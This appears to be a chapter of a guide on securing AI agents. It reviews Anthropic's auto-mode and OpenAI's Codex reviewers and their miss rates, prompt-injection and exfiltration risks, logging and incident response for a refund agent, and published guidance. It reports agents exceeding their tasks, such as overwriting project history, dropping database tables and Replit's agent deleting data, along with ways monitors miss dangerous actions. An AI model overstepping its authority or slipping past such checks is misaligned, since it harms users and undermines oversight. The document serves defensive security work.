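Anthropic's auto mode lets the agent read files, and edit files inside the project, without a check. For other actions, a fast filter allows or blocks each one and leans towards blocking, which on its own would stop 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower check then reviews whatever the filter blocked, bringing the rate down to 0.4%. Both checks receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might be persuasive, or its tool results, which might contain an attack. As a result, the checks can't tell whether a value came from a real lookup or the agent made it up.

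How many dangerous actions these systems miss depends enormously on the test:

| Test | System | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what Anthropic's staff had asked for | Auto mode | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Auto mode | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands that Anthropic also showed to paid testers | Auto mode | 11% |
| Invented cases of an agent overstepping its task | Codex | 9.7% |
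| Invented prompt injections of three serious kinds | Codex | 0.7% |
| 142 over-broad actions in an outside stress test | Auto mode | 81% |

The first row is the most realistic of the company tests but has only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

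The last row comes from BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the stress test. The test's designers wrote 128 prompts for four maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches and cancelling jobs, and varied how vague and how risky each request was. Of the 253 resulting actions, 93 never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets some kinds of action through unchecked. Among the 160 that reached it, the miss rate was still 70%. Another Claude model judged whether each action was handled correctly, with some human verification, so the exact figure is uncertain. But the prompts tested the weakness that Anthropic had described, and a builder whose users give vague orders should expect a miss rate above 17%.

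The most useful comparison between people and a model comes from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved, but missed six that they had caught. Few other operators have compared a safeguard with its alternative on the same cases. However, the testers had nothing at stake, which makes them a weak baseline.

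Anthropic also used a model to grade harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not clearly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the groups could explain the gap.

The outside firm's test in which no injection got past auto mode provides little evidence of how well auto mode works, because the three Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks even with the safeguards off. Only about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded (0.09%). OpenAI's reviewer made more difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

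A reviewer that only reads a command can miss what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks that auto mode allowed. In one, the user asked the agent to run a deployment tool, which also overwrote the project's source code. In the other, a database command dropped three tables. The researchers' system first runs each command in a sandbox and gives the reviewer a short report of the effects. With that report, the reviewer blocked both tasks. The shop could do something similar by having the refund tool calculate the resulting balance before it pays.

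Google has published the design of its browser agent but no success or failure rates. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a second model that vets each action. This model receives only a description of the action, not the web page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. The design also gives each task one set of sites the agent may read and a smaller set where it may click and type, although Google's first release tracked only the second set. The agent stops for the user's confirmation before it visits banking or medical sites, uses a saved password or makes a purchase. Google continuously generates new attacks and tests whether each engineering change lets more of them through, a practice smaller builders can copy.

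Outside tests are starting to appear, including *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026), which covers Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Until there are more, builders should treat operators' figures as evidence that a safeguard can work, and measure the safeguard again in their own products.

### What to log and what should raise an alarm

Ordinary security logs record that a program started or a file changed, but seldom why. OpenAI therefore has Codex log the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results, use of MCP servers and network requests that the proxy allowed or blocked. When security software reports unusual activity on a programmer's computer, another agent reads these logs and classifies the case as expected behaviour, a harmless mistake or something people need to investigate.

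A log that records only actions may look normal after an attack. Anthropic points out that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data away, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. An investigator needs to know what the model read just before that request, so the log should identify every email, page and note that entered the context.

For the support agent, the programmers could set alarms like these:

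| Signal | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| The provider shows a refund that the log doesn't | A double payment, or a stolen token |
| Refunds this hour far exceed the usual total | An attack or a faulty new version |
| The harness refuses several calls in one run | An injection or a confused agent |
| The agent tries to reach a blocked address | An injection or a compromised package |
| The agent has paid no refunds all morning | A broken tool or an expired credential |

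The first of these signals nearly always means that something is wrong, but the others will produce false alarms. If an alarm goes off wrongly for 1% of 200 daily emails, staff get two false alarms a day. If a real attack comes once every three months, they will see about 180 false alarms for each real one and will stop looking. The shop could have the first signal call someone at any hour and put the rest in a daily report, with a higher threshold for any that should stop the agent automatically. Auto mode, for example, automatically goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

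### What to do first in an incident

Suppose the provider's records show five refunds on Tuesday that don't appear in the log. The shop could respond in this order:

1. *Stop the payments.* Someone switches off refunds and revokes the agent's token. Staff take over the mailbox.
2. *Save the evidence.* The programmers copy the logs, emails, saved notes and version numbers before anyone restarts or repairs anything.
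3. *Find out how far it went.* They search for other runs with the same sender, wording, tool or version, and compare every recent refund with the provider's records.
4. *Repair the damage.* They reverse payments where they can, replace any credentials the agent could have exposed, and remove false notes from its memory. They tell affected customers and, where the law requires it, the authorities.
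5. *Fix the cause and test the fix.* The email or fault that caused the incident joins the regression tests.
6. *Restart in stages.* Refunds come back last, with a low limit.

Stopping the agent comes first because an investigation can take days, and an agent that is still running can keep making payments. Saving evidence comes before repair because deleting a suspicious note or installing an update can destroy the only record of what happened.

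Investigators also have to handle the attacker's text carefully. After Anthropic's phishing exercise, staff shared the working prompt in the company's Slack, and someone noticed that several internal agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the discussion to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt. The shop should keep malicious emails in a folder that no agent can open.

### Delay, privacy and blocked work

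Automated checks usually add a modest delay. In *Shall We Approve?*, a decision took a median of 3.2 seconds, and when the reviewer allowed the command, running it in a sandbox added about half a second. A customer waiting for an email won't notice this, but a coding agent that makes 300 tool calls would lose 16 minutes if every call needed a review. If only 7.2% did, as in OpenAI's example, it would lose about 70 seconds. It is therefore worth letting the sandbox handle routine actions and sending only the rest to the reviewer.

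Isolation can make an agent less reliable and harder to monitor. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and any startup failure in the machine made the product unusable. The company later moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. The virtual machine also hid the agent from the security software that companies install on their computers. Administrators can export Cowork's logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits this is not the same as live monitoring.

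Detailed logs create a privacy problem, because the text most useful for explaining an incident is often a customer's private message. The shop could keep the short entries for a year and the full emails for 30 days, in separate storage that only two people can open. But it then could not reconstruct an attack that it discovered two months after it happened. Card numbers and passwords should never enter either log.

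Even a low false-alarm rate affects long tasks. If a check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 100 checked actions has about a 33% chance of at least one wrong refusal (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰), assuming the refusals are independent. This is tolerable if the agent can find another way, as Codex did after more than half of the refusals it received. One company described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* found a refusal in about 10% of its session records but did not say how many were mistakes.

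People switch off safeguards that get in their way. OpenAI deliberately let its code-review agent miss slightly more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers bypass a slow or noisy tool. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with all permission checks turned off. The shop's staff can't turn off the refund rules, but they can get around them by paying refunds by hand. The programmers should count how often staff pay a refund that the agent's rules had blocked, since a rising number probably means a rule is too strict.

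## Published guidance for builders and the evidence behind it

Governments, industry groups and model providers publish guidance for builders of AI agents. Their documents agree on many recommendations but seldom report how well a safeguard works. None of them is law, so builders have to decide which recommendations are worth the effort.

### Guidance from six cyber agencies

The main government document is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with two US agencies, CISA and the National Security Agency, and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. They published it in May 2026 for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry. It is not binding, and the agencies accept no responsibility for losses that result from relying on it.

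The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented scenario:

- *Privilege.* An agent has more access than its job requires. In the scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, and gains the agent's power to approve payments.
- *Design and configuration.* The builder sets the agent up unsafely. A support agent checks permissions only when it starts, so an attacker who later takes over one component can keep using them and reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.
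- *Behaviour.* An agent does something its builder did not intend, either by itself or because someone manipulated it. For example, an agent that has to keep a system running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
- *Structure.* A fault spreads between connected agents and tools, as when one agent invents an answer and the next treats it as fact.
- *Accountability.* Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and nobody can tell from the logs which one made the mistake.

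These categories overlap. A refund tool without a limit is both a privilege problem and a configuration problem, and it becomes a behaviour problem when the model misreads a price. The categories work better as prompts for a design review than as a way to classify incidents.

The agencies recommend more than 100 practices and say whether each group is mainly for developers, vendors or operators. The shop both builds and runs its support agent, so all the groups apply to it, but some of the practices involve training the model, which a shop that rents its model usually can't do. The agencies don't rank the practices, so a team of two programmers gets little help choosing where to start.

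They suggest considering whether an organisation could simplify or drop a repetitive task instead of automating it. Their most demanding advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. An agent that reads customers' addresses and pays refunds arguably doesn't meet this condition, and neither would most of the agents in the survey for *Measuring Agents in Production*. The shop could come closer to following this advice by letting the agent draft refunds for staff to pay.

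### OWASP's ten risks

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced a list of ten risks for people who build or defend agents. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors, including security researchers and companies that use agents or sell security technology. The reviewers included experts from NIST (the US standards agency), Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute. Following the list is voluntary.

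The launch article names a real incident or demonstrated attack for six of the ten risks:

| Risk | Example in the launch article |
|---|---|
| Goal hijacking | EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse | Amazon Q |
| Identity and privilege abuse | None |
| Supply-chain vulnerabilities | GitHub MCP exploit |
| Unexpected code execution | AutoGPT flaw |
| Memory and context poisoning | Gemini memory attack |
| Insecure communication between agents | None |
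| Cascading failures | None |
| Exploitation of people's trust in agents | None |
| Rogue agents | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues call the risks "the lived experience of the first generation of agentic adopters". That is too strong for EchoLeak, which has no known victims. The other four risks may still be real, even though examples are missing. The experiments in which people approved dangerous requests are good evidence that misplaced trust is a problem.

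The Replit entry could mislead builders. The article associates rogue agents with misalignment and concealment, but the published facts also fit ordinary mistakes by an agent with too much access. A builder who attributes the incident to a rogue agent might look for a better-behaved model instead of separating the databases.

The list also introduces the principle of "least agency", which the security company Aikido summarises as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes a little further than least privilege. The support agent may need access to the refund tool, but the shop can still bar it from paying large refunds by itself.

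OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* is a guide for developers, security professionals and decision-makers, according to OWASP's *Whitepapers/Guides* page. Help Net Security reports that the 2025 edition catalogued plausible threats, while the 2026 edition cites documented flaws, vendor notices or breach reports for nearly every category. It links prompt injection to six of the ten risks. But 28 of the 53 projects in its survey are coding agents, so the report probably describes the problems of coding agents better than those of support agents.

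The report also argues that the same team should handle an agent's safety and its security. The excess permission that let Replit's agent delete data by mistake would also have let an attacker delete it.

Help Net Security reported nearly 47,000 downloads during the LiteLLM attack, but PyPI, which ran the registry, counted more than 119,000. Help Net Security's figures therefore need checking against original records.

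### NIST's work on agent identity

By spring 2026, NIST had mostly asked questions about AI agents. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative promotes industry-led standards, supports open-source protocols and funds or conducts research on agent security and identity. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST's AI centre, CAISI, asked the public about threats, safeguards and ways to assess them, with answers due in March. CAISI also planned sessions on the difficulties of using agents in finance, health care and education, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

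A separate NIST concept paper covers how agents prove who they are and what they are allowed to do. In it, NIST asks about audit records, non-repudiation (ensuring that nobody can later deny having authorised an action) and controls against prompt injection. ExecutiveGov lists existing standards that the project might use, including OAuth and OpenID Connect, which many websites use for logins.

The Frontier Model Forum doubts that these standards are enough, because they assume predictable software and a single authenticated person or machine. The support agent works for the shop but handles a particular customer's order, so its access should depend on both the shop and the customer. Builders can't wait for NIST to settle this, since the concept paper imposes no requirements, but a separate account with short-lived tokens already covers much of what the shop needs.

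### Advice from model providers

The Frontier Model Forum published its issue brief in June 2026 after discussions with security experts at its member companies and elsewhere. The brief offers voluntary guidance to model makers, businesses that deploy agents, and users. It asks deployers to use sandboxes, least privilege, monitoring, checks on inputs and outputs and, where appropriate, audit logs. This leaves much of the work to the member companies' customers. That is partly reasonable, since only a shop, for example, can limit its own refund tool, but the members also have an interest in how the work is divided.

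OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* is more practical. It is for people who use the company's Agent Builder, and gives specific instructions:

- Keep untrusted text out of developer messages, which carry more weight than user messages.
- Pass data between steps in fixed formats, such as a choice from a short list, so that an attacker has less room for hidden instructions.
- Screen users' inputs for personal data and attempts to bypass the rules.
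- Grade the agent's decisions and tool calls as well as its final answers.

Some of the page's other advice is weaker. It recommends clearer prompts and examples as the best way to stop an agent offering a refund it shouldn't, but a limit in the refund tool is a stronger safeguard against overpayment. In June 2026 the page still recommended GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini for their resistance to injections, although OpenAI had released newer models and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks had usually succeeded against an undefended GPT-5 Mini.

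### How much evidence each recommendation has

This table covers eight common recommendations. "Agencies" means the six that wrote the joint guidance.

| Recommendation | Who makes it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Agencies, OWASP, Frontier Model Forum | Incidents: Replit's agent could not have deleted live data without access to it |
| Approval for high-impact actions | Agencies, Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI | Studies with participants: people catch some bad requests and approve many others |
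| Isolation | Agencies, Frontier Model Forum | Incidents and operators' reports: good examples, but few measurements of harm prevented |
| Approved tools in fixed versions | Agencies | Incidents: fixed versions protected builders from the malicious LiteLLM releases |
| Adversarial testing | Agencies, OWASP | Attack experiments: adaptive attackers beat defences that had passed earlier tests |
| Logging | Agencies, OWASP, Frontier Model Forum | Operators' experience: no controlled comparison |
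| Filters for injections | Agencies, Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI | Attack experiments: filters stop many known attacks but fail often against adaptive ones |
| Fixed formats between steps | OpenAI | Formal designs: strong protection if code also restricts what the agent can do |

The kind of evidence behind a recommendation matters more than the number of bodies that make it. Three bodies recommend logging, and although nobody has run an experiment on it, investigations clearly need records. Three also recommend filters, which researchers have tested thoroughly, with disappointing results.

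### Detection and human approval

The three sources that recommend filters also describe their limits. The agencies expect input controls to only partly mitigate many common risks. OpenAI calls its guardrails an effective first wave of protection but not foolproof on their own. The Frontier Model Forum goes furthest, warning builders not to rely on detection alone and recommending restrictions outside the model that no text can override.

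None of them gives a failure rate for filters, and adaptive attacks often got past the classifiers that Nasr and colleagues tested. The shop should therefore set its refund limits as if it had no filter.

The advice on human approval conflicts more directly. OpenAI advises having end users confirm every MCP tool operation, even those that only read data. If the shop connected its three tools through MCP, an email that led to a refund would need at least three approvals, and 200 such emails a day would need at least 600. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests staff would miss many of the dangerous operations.

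The agencies recommend requiring human approval only for actions that could do serious harm or are hard to reverse. They want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. Limiting approval in this way fits the evidence on approval fatigue better than requiring it more widely. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some approval steps may create only "the illusion of oversight" if people click through them.

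For high-stakes actions, the agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree, in addition to a person's approval. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so using code to check a payment against the payment provider's records would be more independent and cheaper than asking more agents.

### Who is responsible for which part

Suppose the shop buys its support agent from a software company instead of building it. An AI company trained the model, the software company wrote the harness, and the shop chose the settings. The agent then pays a $4,500 refund for a lamp. The AI company points out that it never promised a model immune to injections. The software company replies that its product had a refund limit that the shop could have switched on. The shop's owner says nobody told her it was off.

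The Frontier Model Forum divides the work among model makers, deployers, toolmakers, outside services and users, and wants the guidance for each group to fit what that group controls. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle who should act when two groups could prevent the same loss. The agencies tell organisations to state in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risks, but leave those choices to the organisations.

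The parties can settle much of this before the agent goes live. A short agreement could require the shop to choose the limit and the software company to enforce it, with refunds blocked until the shop has chosen. It should also cover who tests the agent after a model update, who can switch it off and who must tell whom about an incident. Safe defaults matter especially here because the software company knows more about how the agent can fail than a lamp shop does.

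### Little guidance on reliability

The documents contain much more advice about attacks than about how often an agent may be wrong. The agencies recommend releasing an agent in stages and using evaluations to decide when to increase or reduce its autonomy. They don't specify a success rate, a number of runs or an acceptable number of serious errors. The Frontier Model Forum says the field still needs standard tests of how reliably agents perform sensitive tasks, even when no attacker is present.

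The guidance could require builders to set their own error thresholds. A universal threshold would make little sense, since a wrong film recommendation does less harm than a wrong payment. A shop, for example, could state the maximum rate of wrong refunds it would accept, the number of test runs used to estimate the agent's actual rate, and the error rate at which it would withdraw the agent. Without such a statement, a shop can test its agent on six emails and claim to have evaluated it.

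The agencies warn that gaps in current testing methods can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible", which is a further reason to limit the agent's powers.

### Which documents a builder can test against

A requirement is testable if two people who examine the same agent would usually agree on whether it passes. The requirements in OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) come closest to this. The standard is written for developers, security engineers and auditors, and version 1.0 has 191 requirements at three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, Level 2 for systems that handle personal data or serve customers, and Level 3 for critical or high-value systems. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems, which would include the support agent. A companion wiki suggests how to check each requirement and notes where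 the available tools are immature.

Even a testable requirement can be too weak. One requires builders to verify that agents' login credentials "rotate on a defined schedule". A shop that changed them every ten years would pass, so the shop has to add a specific interval, such as ten minutes for a refund token.

Builders who stop at a lower level can also miss important requirements. One version of the standard's chapter on agents, *Orchestration and Agentic Action*, requires limits on time, spending and repeated calls at Level 1, but requires testing that the system remains consistent after a partial failure only at Level 3. A payment that succeeds just before a timeout is a partial failure, so a shop that stopped at Level 2 could miss the test that would reveal a double refund. Builders should therefore include any higher-level requirement that covers their most expensive mistakes.

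The other documents are less consistently testable. Some of the agencies' practices are easy to test, such as denying access to any agent missing from a register and preventing agents from changing their own privileges. Others, such as "robust input validation", leave the builder to decide what is good enough. Several of OpenAI's instructions are testable. For example, a programmer can search the code for untrusted text in developer messages. The ten risks, the Frontier Model Forum's brief and NIST's questions help a builder think about an agent, but they don't include pass-or-fail tests.

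In September 2026 OWASP (2026) also announced an Agent Control Standard for securing agents. It is too new to have a record of use.

### Turning a principle into a test

The agencies tell organisations to prevent agents from carrying out "high impact actions" without prior human approval. Two programmers could easily disagree about whether a $150 refund has a high impact, and about whether an approval from last week still counts. The shop could rewrite the recommendation like this:

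*The refund tool pays more than $200 only if a named employee has approved that order and that exact amount within the past 24 hours. It accepts each approval once.*

The programmers can then test the rule on a dummy payment account:

| Request to the refund tool | Required result |
|---|---|
| $380 with no approval | No payment |
| $380 with an approval for another order | No payment |
| $480 when the employee approved $380 | No payment |
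| $380 with an approval from last week | No payment |
| $380 with a valid approval | One payment of $380 |
| A new $380 request that reuses the approval | No payment |

Builders should send all six requests through each of the three routes to the tool, which are the mailbox, the chat window and the overnight run. A wrong result in any of these 18 checks blocks the release.

The shop chose the $200 figure itself. The programmers could catch a series of smaller refunds by adding a second rule that requires approval for any refund that takes the day's total above, say, $2,000. Under either rule, the employee could still approve a request without reading it.

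### Legal duties that reach builders

A contract can make voluntary guidance binding. OWASP suggests that buyers refer to specific AISVS requirements when they assess AI vendors. For example, a retailer could make Level 2 a condition of buying a support agent.

Help Net Security lists four laws that also set deadlines for reporting incidents, but they apply to different businesses. The EU's DORA gives financial firms four hours to report a major incident. NIS2 requires essential and other important services in the EU to give an early warning within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours, and California's SB 53 allows 15 days, but both apply to companies that develop the most advanced models. The lamp shop probably falls outside all four. A builder whose customer is a bank may still have to report within hours, because the bank will need the facts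 in time to meet its own deadline.

Data protection law is more likely to apply to the shop. If its agent sends one EU customer's address to another customer, the General Data Protection Regulation generally requires the shop to notify the regulator within 72 hours, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. An ordinary mistake by the model can trigger this duty, even if no attacker is involved.

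The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. Under the text adopted in 2024, these companies must report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents from 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. A company that sells a support agent as a software product may have to do this, but a shop that builds one for its own use probably doesn't. Lawmakers have also changed when parts of the EU's AI Act take effect, so builders should check the amended text rather than an older compliance calendar.
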